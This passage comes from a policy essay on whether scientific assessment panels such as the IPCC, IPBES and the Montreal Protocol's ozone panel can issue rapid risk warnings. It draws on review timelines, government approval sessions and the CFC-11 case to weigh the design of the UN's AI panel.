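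The current fast-track assessment, on how to monitor biodiversity, shows that the shorter review is optional. Its single external review ran from 5 November 2025 to 7 January 2026, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *External Review Opens for IPBES Monitoring Assessment on Biodiversity and Nature's Contributions* (2025). Those nine weeks are one more than the standard minimum for a review by governments and experts, although they included the end-of-year holidays. This assessment is quicker because it has one fewer round of review, and reviewers have no less time to read it. The fast track takes less than three years, but nothing in the procedure would get a warning out within weeks.

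### Thirty months of AI progress

The harm from a slow report depends on how quickly its subject changes. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a human programmer. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months.

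The 1.5°C report took 30 months, a little over four doublings at the slower rate and seven and a half at the faster one. If the best AI systems could handle one-hour programming tasks when governments commissioned such a report, they could handle tasks of about 20 hours at the slower rate by the time governments approved it, or about 180 hours at the faster rate, which is more than four working weeks. A standard three-year IPBES assessment would span five to nine doublings.

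The authors also have to stop considering new studies at some point. For the 1.5°C report, they could use a study in the second draft if it had been submitted to a journal by October 2017, but they could use it in the final draft only if a journal had accepted it by April 2018, about six months before the approval session. A report on AI with the same cut-off would be roughly one doubling out of date on the day it appeared, not counting the time the underlying studies took.

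The exact numbers call for caution because they come from one study of software tasks, the trend may not hold for 30 months, and the length of a task does not measure danger. A system can become much more useful to programmers without becoming more dangerous in any particular way. But even at half that rate, 30 months would bring two to four doublings, and a report that described the abilities of the best systems at the start would be badly wrong about them by the end. Bengio says in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

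Climate findings go out of date more slowly than findings about AI. The 1.5°C report estimated that global sea-level rise by 2100 would be 10 centimetres lower with 1.5°C of warming than with 2°C. Approving that finding a year later would have made little difference to the people who use it. Some findings about AI would probably last as well, such as the finding that companies in two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Findings about what the newest systems can do will not last, and these matter most for an alert.

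The UN panel's 120 days correspond to between half a doubling and one doubling. The panel describes its report as a snapshot that needs "a commitment to revision" and plans to update it throughout the year. This is a sensible way to keep the report current, but it doesn't help with a danger that appears and does its damage between updates.

### Which delays come from science

Roughly half of the time spent on the 1.5°C report went to procedure and half to scientific work. Scoping, choosing the authors, the governments' final review and the weeks around the approval session took about 65 weeks. These stages exist mainly because governments commission and approve the report. Writing and revising the three drafts, together with the two reviews in which experts took part, took about another 65 weeks.

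This division is only approximate. Scoping is partly scientific, because it involves deciding what the report should cover. Governments took part in the second review, and some of their comments may have improved the science. Researchers also made use of the early months. At the time of the Paris Agreement, too little research compared 1.5°C with 2°C, and Livingston recounts how the IPCC called on researchers to produce new studies in time for the report. A panel that reviews existing research cannot go faster than the research, however short its procedures are. Even with the new studies, the literature was thin enough to limit what the report could say.

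Writing and revising took up most of the scientific half, at 50 weeks, while the two reviews took 15. Much of the revising was in response to comments. The second draft received 25,476 of them, about 340 for each of the 74 coordinating and lead authors, who had 14 weeks to work through them and finish the final draft while doing their own jobs. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes their replies along with the drafts. This work is slow for good reasons, but the amount depends on how broad the report is, and a text on one danger that cites 30 documents would not receive 25,000 comments.

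The evidence suggests that IPCC and IPBES reports are slow more because of their breadth and procedures than because careful work is inherently slow. The UN's AI panel already avoids most of the procedural delay, because its members are in place and it needs no government's approval. The scientific work should take much less time when the subject is narrow.

### What the long process buys

A faster panel would lose some benefits of the current procedure. Livingston reports the view that governments are more likely to accept a report if they agreed on its outline. They have chosen the questions and had two chances to comment in writing, so they can hardly claim that the report surprised them. This is hard to test because the IPCC has never skipped these steps for a special report. Even after a long process, some governments rejected the agricultural assessment.

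Longer schedules also let more people take part. Experts from developing countries made up 53% of the land report's authors, the first time they were the majority in an IPCC report, and nomination rounds help the bureaux assemble such teams. In Sofia in 2024, opponents of a quicker schedule for the next main reports argued that it would make contributing harder for these experts. The UN panel recruits its members worldwide, so it starts with some of this breadth, but a small group that writes an alert over a weekend will probably consist of whoever is available and already familiar with the subject.

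Thousands of outside reviewers are likely to find errors that 91 people have missed, and the published replies let anyone see how the authors dealt with an objection. An alert needs this review more than any other part of the process, because a wrong warning does more damage than a wrong sentence deep in a long report. Review is also the part that conflicts most directly with speed, because the IPCC and IPBES both give reviewers of a full report at least six weeks, except by special decision.

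Reviewers get that long because they read drafts of hundreds of pages alongside their own work. A five-page warning takes an afternoon to read and perhaps another day to check against its sources. A panel could get useful outside review within two or three days if it had already found willing reviewers who covered the likely subjects and had declared their conflicts of interest. If it started looking on the day of the incident, finding reviewers could easily take longer than the review.

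## How governments approve the text line by line

Governments usually spend about a week going through the summary of an IPCC report, which takes two years or more to produce. In that week they can weaken a sentence, drop it, or argue until time runs out. If a panel had to approve its warnings this way, a warning could be delayed by a week and then not be issued at all.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

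The IPCC's rules set out three levels of endorsement, which differ in how closely governments examine the text.

| Level | What governments do | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | All Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Agree the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of a cycle; overview chapters of methodology reports |
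| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing its lines | The full chapters of the main volumes and special reports |

Each main volume belongs to one of three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Governments approve its summary at a session of that working group. The plenary must then accept the summary without changes, because every government could attend the earlier session. After that, according to the IPCC's fact sheet on approval, authors may change the chapters only to fix minor errors or to make them consistent with the summary. Negotiating the summary can therefore also affect chapters that governments never discuss line by line.

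The IPCC publishes technical papers and workshop proceedings without endorsement. Authors finish technical papers in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board. These papers may draw only on material already in IPCC reports, so they could not warn of a danger that had just appeared.

### Inside an approval session

Two social scientists have described these sessions in detail. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on plenaries she observed between 2014 and 2022, and Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* draws on observation and interviews with participants.

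The authors have about two weeks to revise the summary after governments send their last written comments. Governments often receive the revised text only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Hughes found that the chairs time this carefully, because delegates can build stronger positions against the text if they get it early, but start the week by complaining if they get it late.

In the hall, delegates sit in alphabetical order by country. Staff project the passage under discussion on a screen and highlight it in yellow. Its authors, who sit on a podium with the chairs, explain it and where the chapters give evidence for it. Delegates then ask questions and propose changes, and the authors say whether each proposal fits the chapters. Staff enter the changes on the screen as tracked changes. When nobody else asks to speak, the chair takes the silence as agreement and moves on.

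If a few delegations still object, the chair sends them with the authors to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, they go to a contact group in a separate room, where two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, act as neutral chairs. The group may need minutes or days. When it brings its wording back to the plenary, delegations can reopen the debate. If no wording satisfies everyone, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the passage.

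The authors' main power is to refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. De Pryck writes that the IPCC could not override them without exposing itself to severe criticism. This power works well against false sentences but much less well against vague or missing ones, because a summary can omit a finding without contradicting it. In those cases, authors can only make threats. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. After the authors said they would resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

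Consensus doesn't always give a single government a veto. At a session in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegate, Mohammad Al-Sabban, objected to wording that a contact group had settled without any Saudi delegate present. When the lead author, Ben Santer, protested, Al-Sabban told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection once it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Governments dislike being named this way, so the threat of a footnote can make a lone objector give in, but it is much less effective against a group of countries that object together.

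Participation is very uneven. Hughes counted 177 countries that attended the approval of at least one of five synthesis reports. Of these, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who cannot attend the plenary and a contact group at the same time. At the 2021 and 2022 sessions that approved the three main volumes, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. In practice, about 30 delegations are active, and the others mostly consent by staying silent.

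### Four figures that governments deleted

The best-documented deletion happened in April 2014, when governments were approving the summary on cutting emissions. The deleted material grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. The 1992 climate treaty and its Kyoto Protocol instead divided countries into developed and developing, and the Protocol required only developed countries to cut emissions. By 2014, governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and how to group countries was among their most contentious questions.

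Hughes traces the dispute through written comments on the draft. Developed countries wanted the summary to put more weight on present and future emissions, which were growing fastest in the developing world. One of them called the old categories too broad to be useful to policymakers. Developing countries wanted the text to stress historical emissions and the commitments of developed countries. China complained that the draft singled out 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term trends and emissions per person.

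A contact group worked on the passage for three days without reaching agreement. Governments then deleted four figures, all the related paragraphs and the pointers to the relevant chapters from the summary, without having to show that the figures were wrong. Those who opposed the income groups said openly that they feared policymakers would use the summary in the treaty talks. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them, and the authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science* soon afterwards.

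Governments cut findings from the summary, the part that ministers and journalists read, but the analysis remained in the chapters. A short alert has no chapters, so a finding deleted from it would be lost unless the authors published it elsewhere.

Most changes are smaller than deletions. De Pryck judges that most government comments make the text clearer and give the authors a useful "reality check". But some changes weaken the text, often its statements of certainty. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia asked to qualify the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. In another session that year, a lead author reportedly walked out after governments lowered the stated certainty of a finding. An alert would be especially exposed to this pressure because it would consist almost entirely of uncertain statements.

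### How long sessions last

In-person sessions are planned for four or five days, and most run through the last night. The three sessions that approved the main volumes in 2021 and 2022 took place online and were scheduled for two weeks each. Delegates are often still debating the first paragraphs at the end of the second day, because commenting on the introduction takes no expertise and almost every delegation has an opinion on it.

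Approval meetings ran over as early as the IPCC's first report. In 1990 the meeting on its overall summary ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates crowded on the podium and shouting at each other. In the next cycle, the working group on responses to climate change needed an extra session because the draft valued a statistical life more highly in rich countries than in poor ones. In 2007 the session on the impacts of climate change ran all night and into an extra day, and some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had attended.

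Approval also makes summaries longer because governments ask for additions and qualifications. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted to make it harder to use.

A typical summary has about 30 pages, so a five-day session gets through about six pages a day. At that pace, governments could approve a five-page alert in a day or so. The larger delay would come before the session, when governments have to gather, consult their experts and send instructions to their delegates.

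IPBES uses the same model, as does the UN Environment Programme for its *Global Environment Outlook*. De Pryck cites a 2019 study by Hughes and Alice Vadrot, who followed a struggle over the term "biocultural diversity" at IPBES and found close parallels with the IPCC.

### What governments' agreement is worth

Defenders of this procedure argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". If a climate negotiator disputes an approved finding, others can answer that the negotiator's own government accepted it. Defenders expect this to settle the science before negotiations start.

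There is some evidence that approved texts carry this weight. At the Bali summit in 2007, negotiators considered a box from that year's report that proposed how to share emission cuts between rich and poor countries, although they eventually rejected its approach. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that the 2013 and 2014 reports have been credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Campaigners also use the summaries as evidence in court. The deletions of 2014 also suggest that the texts matter, since governments would be unlikely to have fought for three days over a text they could ignore.

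Governments can still dispute a report they have approved. After governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States put a statement in the minutes saying that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate summit two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report. The United States has since withdrawn from the IPCC, which has put the panel's budget under pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Approval makes it harder for governments that want to stay in the process to dispute a finding, but it doesn't bind a government that is willing to accept the consequences or leave.

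Before the approval session, authors try to foresee which statements governments will not tolerate, and De Pryck writes that this can lead them to censor themselves. Social scientists have also found that the agreed language tends to avoid naming the actors or sectors behind the problem. A climate summary can still be useful without those names, but a warning about a dangerous AI system would be much less useful if it could not identify whose system it was.

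### Six sessions without a timetable

Governments also decide when the IPCC's reports appear, and since January 2024 they have not agreed on dates for the three main volumes of the current cycle. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake before they set new national targets. The second stocktake ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Some countries want all three volumes published by then, while others want at least one published later.

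Governments struggled to fit IPCC cycles to the stocktake before the current cycle. In 2017 they began to consider a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with updates halfway through, or the usual seven-year cycle with special reports timed for the stocktake. The task group they set up ended in deadlock. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) recounts this history for the Third World Network, which follows the negotiations from the perspective of developing countries.

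Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028 so that the stocktake can rest on the newest science, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. At the October 2025 session in Lima, Australia also said that IPCC reports let countries with little climate science of their own take part in international meetings. Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport (2025), in *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, also report the argument that a longer schedule would burden authors, who would have more new literature to assess and might drop out.

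Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are among the governments that want more time. India says it is concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC's work should not be tied to one political process. Kenya says back-to-back reviews overload the officials who organise them. Russia wants enough time for authors to finish their drafts and for reviewers to read them. Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions.

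These complaints have some basis. In an IPCC survey, almost a third of the developing countries and economies in transition that replied had held no national review of any report from two earlier cycles, compared with an eighth of developed countries. But many small island states, which have some of the smallest delegations, want the faster schedule, so lack of staff cannot be the whole explanation. A late report would also suit a government that preferred a weaker stocktake, though the record does not show how much this motivates any particular country.

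In Lima, the scientists who lead the working groups offered a compromise with longer reviews and two months between approval sessions. Chile, Costa Rica, Malaysia, New Zealand and many island states accepted it, but Saudi Arabia and India held out for 2029. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said such disagreement was unprecedented so early in a cycle. The dispute also spread to routine business, and Saudi Arabia refused to approve the minutes of an earlier session because they recorded "general support" for some positions. Governments then argued over whether "noting" the budget forecasts for 2027 and 2028 would prejudge the timetable, and settled this with a footnote.

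By the sixth session, in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, delegates had narrowed seven options to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The fastest and slowest options end only ten months apart, and governments have argued about the choice for almost three years. India pointed out that none of the four would deliver all the volumes before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening without a decision and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Governments had also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC facing a funding crisis.

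Sessions have also run late. The Hangzhou session in February 2025 closed more than 30 hours behind schedule, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Skea said in Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026) that many countries, notably smaller ones most exposed to climate change, had to leave the Addis Ababa session because it overran. Delay therefore shifts influence towards governments that can afford to keep several delegates there for an extra day or two.

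Governments resumed the session online in December and agreed on a 2027 budget early on 4 December. They postponed talks on the AR7 timetable until their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* of 7 December (2026) describes the budget as partial.

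The authors have kept drafting throughout, so the dispute has not stopped the science. It also shows how quickly a plenary can meet when it has to. Skea promised to reconvene at the earliest opportunity, with the budget due to run out at the end of the year. The online session opened on 1 December, 46 days after he suspended the talks. The annual climate summit fell in between, which probably explains part of the wait. Even so, if a warning had needed a plenary, governments would not have begun discussing it for more than six weeks.

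### What the UN panel gives up

The experts on the UN's AI panel publish without government approval, so none of this applies to them. If the Assembly had copied the IPCC's model, governments would have had to approve every warning by consensus. The United States or China, home to most of the leading AI developers, could have delayed a brief about one of its own companies, or agreed to it only in exchange for softer wording. A government objecting alone might have given way to the threat of a footnote, as Saudi Arabia did in 1995, but a leading AI country with allies would have had less reason to.

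In return, the panel can no longer claim that governments own its findings. A minister who dislikes a brief can say that forty individuals wrote it and that no government agreed to it. Officials also won't have spent a week questioning the authors, so fewer people in ministries will understand the findings well enough to defend them at home. Critics can also argue that the text reflects the concerns of whoever sits on the panel. Oweke warns in his Council on Foreign Relations article that complete isolation from governments can make a panel's findings irrelevant to policymakers.

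In the 2025 negotiations, governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the panel. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating its experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments would give it administrative and governance guidance. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted to keep UN agencies at a distance, because these compete for mandates and donors' money and might steer the panel to suit themselves. So they limited the UN to administrative and logistical support, and drew the secretariat's support from several agencies instead of entrusting it to the UN's digital office.

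The IPCC's history helps explain the developing countries' position. Scientists from a few rich countries write most of its summaries, and Americans, Germans and Britons made up about a third of the drafting authors in the last two cycles. Hughes describes the approval session as the place where developing countries can contest how those authors frame the problem. Without such a session, a government that distrusts the experts has no formal chance to object before publication. The UN panel's wide membership only partly solves this problem, because its members do not speak for their governments.

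The developed countries could also point to the IPCC. The AI negotiations ran through the second year of the IPCC's timetable dispute, and its plenary in Hangzhou had just shown how governments meeting in plenary can stall a panel's work. Oweke doesn't say whether that example influenced anyone.

Skipping line-by-line government approval seems to suit an AI risk alert. Approval gives governments ownership of the text, which helps over years of negotiations as delegates return to the same agreed sentences, but a warning about a live danger may be out of date within weeks. Losing that ownership would matter more if a brief became the basis for an international agreement, because governments that had never accepted its findings could reopen them during negotiations. Some IPCC scholars have proposed moving the most controversial political questions into separate processes free of government influence,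 which is close to the design the UN General Assembly chose for its AI panel.

The panel could recover part of what it gives up without going back to line-by-line approval. It could send governments a draft brief for a day or two, invite factual corrections and publish the replies, while keeping the final say over the text. This would take little time and show which governments had been consulted, but it would also give a company's home government early notice of a damaging finding. Alternatively, governments could endorse a brief after publication, judging it as a whole without editing it, as they do under the acceptance procedure. That would keep the alert fast and leave the political argument for later. The dispute over "welcoming" the 1.5°C report suggests that governments might still refuse, but the warning would already be public.

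## Whether assessment panels have ever acted urgently

Panels can be slow even when governments don't have to approve what they publish. The IPCC and IPBES publish some texts without government approval, and the scientific panel that serves the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, publishes all its reports that way. None of the three appears to have warned of a new danger within weeks. The shortest gap between the first public news of a danger and a panel's text about it was about six months.

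### The IPCC's technical papers and expert meetings

In principle, the technical paper is the IPCC's quickest formal product. IPCC rules require experts and governments to review the draft together for at least four weeks, and governments then review the final draft for at least four more. That is eight weeks in total, compared with 22 for a special report. The climate treaty's annual conference can request a paper, and the Bureau can agree to it without waiting for a plenary. If the text omits a government's view, the Bureau can add a footnote, so governments don't have to negotiate the wording in a plenary.

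The IPCC's latest technical paper, *Climate Change and Water* (Bates, Kundzewicz and colleagues, 2008), describes how warming affects the world's freshwater. Two international water programmes proposed the subject to the IPCC plenary in April 2002, more than six years before the paper came out in June 2008, according to hydrology.nl's *IPCC Technical Paper on Climate Change and Water*. In November 2002 a meeting in Geneva recommended a technical paper instead of a special report, based mainly on the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, which did not appear until 2007.

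According to an IPCC presentation (2008), scoping began in early 2006, the authors first met in February 2007, and the Bureau finalised the text in April 2008. Even without the years of waiting, the work took 14 months from the authors' first meeting. The paper was the sixth in its series and seems to have been the last.

Much of the wait arises because the papers can use only material already in IPCC reports. Authors may go back to the studies those reports relied on and use the same models and scenarios, but a new finding has to wait for the next full report. Governments presumably accept not approving the papers because they have already accepted the reports the papers draw on.

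Expert meetings have no such limit on content, and their proceedings need neither approval nor formal review. But a working group or the plenary must approve each meeting in advance as useful for work the IPCC has already planned. Plenaries are usually months apart, so the IPCC could hardly call an expert meeting in response to a sudden event.

The IPCC's rules do leave one quicker route. Its chair and the co-chairs of the relevant working group can co-sponsor another body's meeting without asking governments. A national academy could convene experts within a week or two and publish their findings with the IPCC's name attached and a disclaimer that the IPCC had not endorsed them.

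No IPCC expert meeting seems to have served an urgent purpose. The IPCC co-sponsored a workshop with IPBES on biodiversity and climate change, but the subject came from the work programme that governments had adopted at the IPBES plenary in 2019. The experts met in December 2020 and published their report almost six months later, on 10 June 2021, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–24 June 2021* (2021).

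### The IPBES workshop on pandemics

IPBES came closer to reacting to an event. After the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, the IPBES Bureau and Multidisciplinary Expert Panel cited the "extraordinary situation" and decided to hold an online workshop on how pandemics relate to the loss of nature, according to IPBES's *Report on the workshop on biodiversity and pandemics* (2021).

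The IPBES workshop did not need to wait for a plenary because it formally supported an assessment whose scoping governments had already approved. That assessment, known as the nexus assessment, covers the links among biodiversity, water, food and health. IPBES also has separate rules for workshop reports, which carry a prominent disclaimer that the plenary has not reviewed, endorsed or approved them (IPBES, 2020).

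Governments and other organisations nominated 116 experts. The Expert Panel chose 22, including five who were already working on other IPBES assessments, and they met from 27 to 31 July. From 2 to 16 October, 66 outside reviewers sent about 1,400 comments on the draft. IPBES presented the report to the press on 29 October, 13 days after the review closed. This first version had no layout, according to a notice from the InterAcademy Partnership, and IPBES published the designed version six weeks later. Another panel with an urgent report could also publish the text before the layout is done.

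The process took 94 days from the opening of the workshop. The experts spent nine weeks producing a draft for review, and the review and the final revision took about two weeks each. If the 22 experts shared the revision evenly, each dealt with about five comments a day. The IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming took 14 weeks to revise after its second review because it had received many more comments, though its authors worked at a similar rate of about three and a half comments each a day.

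Choosing the experts quickly may have led to overlapping affiliations. Three of the 22, including the workshop's chair, Peter Daszak, listed the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance as an affiliation. The General Assembly's limit of two members with the same employer would probably have prevented this on the UN's AI panel. The overlap does not make the findings wrong, but it can easily happen in a small group on a specialised subject, and critics of an unwelcome warning would look for it first.

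Governments discussed the report at the next IPBES plenary, in June 2021. Many wanted to "welcome" it, while others preferred to "take note of" it because the process "did not involve governments", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Some complained that they had been left out at every stage, according to its *Daily report for 15 June 2021* (2021), although IPBES had invited them to nominate experts. After a long negotiation, the plenary thanked the participants for their effort and invited the experts writing later assessments to take the report into account. The objections were mild and came almost eight months after publication, too late to change or delay the text.

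The report doesn't count as a risk alert because it came nine months after the WHO's declaration, when every government already knew about the danger. It covered where pandemics come from and how to prevent later ones, and its organisers saw it mainly as preparation for the nexus assessment. It named no particular threat and would have been about as useful a few months later, though it could be called an early warning of the next pandemic.

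The workshop does show that two small committees can start work outside the normal cycle in response to an event, and publish it without asking governments. The UN panel has a similar but wider freedom to issue thematic briefs, since its briefs do not have to support an assessment that governments have approved.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The ozone panel is a better test because it had to deal with a surprise. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster each year as less of it remained in the foam.

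Measurements by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at 12 remote sites showed that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed, from about 2.1 parts per trillion a year in 2002 to 2012 to about 1.0 in 2015 to 2017. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) also reported that the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air from eastern Asia had begun to carry extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases, which it had not done before 2013.

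With a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. More detailed models suggested that changes in the winds might account for up to half of that increase. They thought it improbable that old foam was leaking faster, because the leak rate would have had to double over about 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

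They published this alarming conclusion while the size of the increase was uncertain by a factor of two and no one knew who was responsible. In a fact sheet dated 10 May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, NOAA wrote that the extra damage to the ozone layer should be minor if countries found and stopped the source soon, but that the layer's recovery would take longer if they did not. In content, the fact sheet and the paper are closer to a risk alert than anything the IPCC or IPBES has published.

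But they were not quick. *Nature* received the paper on 7 November 2017 and published it 27 weeks later, on 16 May 2018. Peer review took 19 of those weeks. The emissions had begun to rise in 2013, so most of the delay came before the paper was submitted, while the scientists waited for enough measurements to tell a real change from natural variation.

The first public warning therefore came from a research team, not the ozone panel, although the two overlapped. Montzka had been lead author of a chapter in the panel's 2010 assessment and later co-wrote the panel's report on CFC-11. An expert who works for a panel can still warn in their own name without waiting for colleagues to agree. Members of the UN panel on AI could presumably do the same, though readers might mistake one member's view for the panel's.

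### What the ozone panel added

Governments reacted to the paper before the panel had reported on it. Eight weeks after publication, CFC-11 took up much of a meeting of the treaty's working group in Vienna from 11 to 14 July 2018, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 July 2018* (2018). China told the meeting that it had begun inspecting sites, testing samples and following leads from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2018). A later EIA briefing (2021) says that the group's investigators had exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 by China's foam makers. Delegates agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions", according to IISD.

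The parties to the treaty made their formal request to the panel at their annual meeting in November 2018. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, they asked for a preliminary summary for the working group's 2019 meeting, an update for the parties' meeting later that year, and a final report for their 2020 meeting. They also gave a second body, the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, until late 2019 to work out where the gas could be coming from.

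The ozone panel had already confirmed by then, in the executive summary of its 2018 assessment, that emissions had risen unexpectedly. It could do so because it publishes an assessment every four years and one was due that year. Had the paper appeared a year later, the next regular assessment would have been three years away.

More evidence came in 2019, again partly from outside the panels. In May, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate, in *Nature*, that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions. In November, the two panels briefed the parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (2019). The technology panel concluded that old foam could not explain the emissions. It estimated that someone must have been producing 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, most likely for new insulating foam. Enforcement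 officials could use these findings to work out what kind of factory to look for, which they could not do from the first paper.

At the same meeting, the ozone panel's scientists showed measurements from 2018 and 2019 that suggested emissions were falling again. They said clearly that the data were unpublished and that the panel had not assessed them. A panel can therefore share new evidence without vouching for it, if it says so, and an AI risk alert could do the same. But this news was good, and governments may be less willing to accept unassessed evidence when the news is bad and concerns them.

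The final report came much later. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, explain that the panel delayed it from late 2020 to include two studies that appeared in February 2021. NOAA announced its release that July in *WMO Releases Final Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021). By then the danger had largely passed. Emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018 and back to their 2008 to 2012 level. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the episode would delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally.

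The first paper probably deserves much of the credit for this fall, since China stepped up enforcement soon after it came out, and global emissions were still high in 2018. But the evidence is not conclusive. Chinese inspectors found much less illegal production than the measurements implied. Eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals, one a raw material for CFC-11, had also begun to drop in about 2016 and 2017, so some producers may have stopped before anyone raised the alarm. The panel's final report came two years after the fall, so it cannot have contributed to it, but it was useful for establishing how much damage the episode had done and how much CFC-11 might still leak from new foam.

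### Late in every case

The table shows the number of months from the event or decision that prompted each text. For CFC-11, the starting point is the May 2018 paper.

| Text | What prompted it | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC technical paper on water | Proposal to the plenary, April 2002 | June 2008 | 74 |
| IPBES–IPCC workshop report on biodiversity and climate change | Governments' decision, May 2019 | June 2021 | 25 |
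| IPBES workshop report on pandemics | WHO declaration, January 2020 | October 2020 | 9 |
| Ozone panel's regular assessment | CFC-11 paper, May 2018 | Late 2018 | About 6 |
| Technology panel's final report on CFC-11 | CFC-11 paper, May 2018 | Presented November 2019 | 18 |
| Ozone panel's final report on CFC-11 | CFC-11 paper, May 2018 | July 2021 | 38 |

Only COVID-19 and CFC-11 were sudden dangers, and in both cases someone other than the panels gave the first warning. The panels then explained the danger, checked it or looked at how to prevent a repeat. This supports the view that assessment and warning are separate jobs. Governments were able to respond to the CFC-11 paper without a panel alert because the treaty already banned the gas, a monitoring network existed and the parties met regularly. A warning about AI would have none of these advantages, or much weaker versions of them.

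The ozone case also complicates the finding that breadth and procedure slow panels down. The final report covered a narrow subject, had 11 authors and needed no line-by-line approval, yet it appeared 32 months after the parties requested it. This was partly because the parties had given the panel two years. The authors also had reason to wait, because each extra year of measurements showed whether the emissions were continuing. The report was not urgent either, because the warning was already out. A panel that needs no line-by-line approval can work quickly, but it probably won't unless someone asks it to or it decides to.

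The ozone panel still works at governments' request. In September 2025 it reported on HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in response to a decision of the parties (Ozone Secretariat, 2025). Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) describe this report, *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, as an update to one from the year before. Such an update can take less than a year, but governments were already dealing with the subject.

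The evidence covers only two sudden events across three bodies, and it supports the claim that panels have not issued alerts better than the claim that they cannot. No government seems to have asked the IPCC, IPBES or the ozone panel for a finding within weeks, so nobody knows how well they would have done. The climate and the ozone layer also change slowly, which gives the scientists little reason to rush. CFC-11, for example, stays in the air for about 50 years, so a few months' delay in stopping a leak does limited harm. Bodies built for emergencies do work in days, but they have standing procedures and staff for it.

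A single panel that published its own warning of a specific new danger within weeks of the first signs, before any other body, would break the pattern. The case could be new or an overlooked one from another field. A panel that tried to meet such a deadline and failed would be just as informative, because it would show that lack of demand is not the only obstacle. A panel that quickly repeated what others had already announced would be a weaker exception, because it would show that panels can write fast but not whether they can be the first to warn. The UN panel's brief of September 2026 is the first serious candidate for a counterexample.

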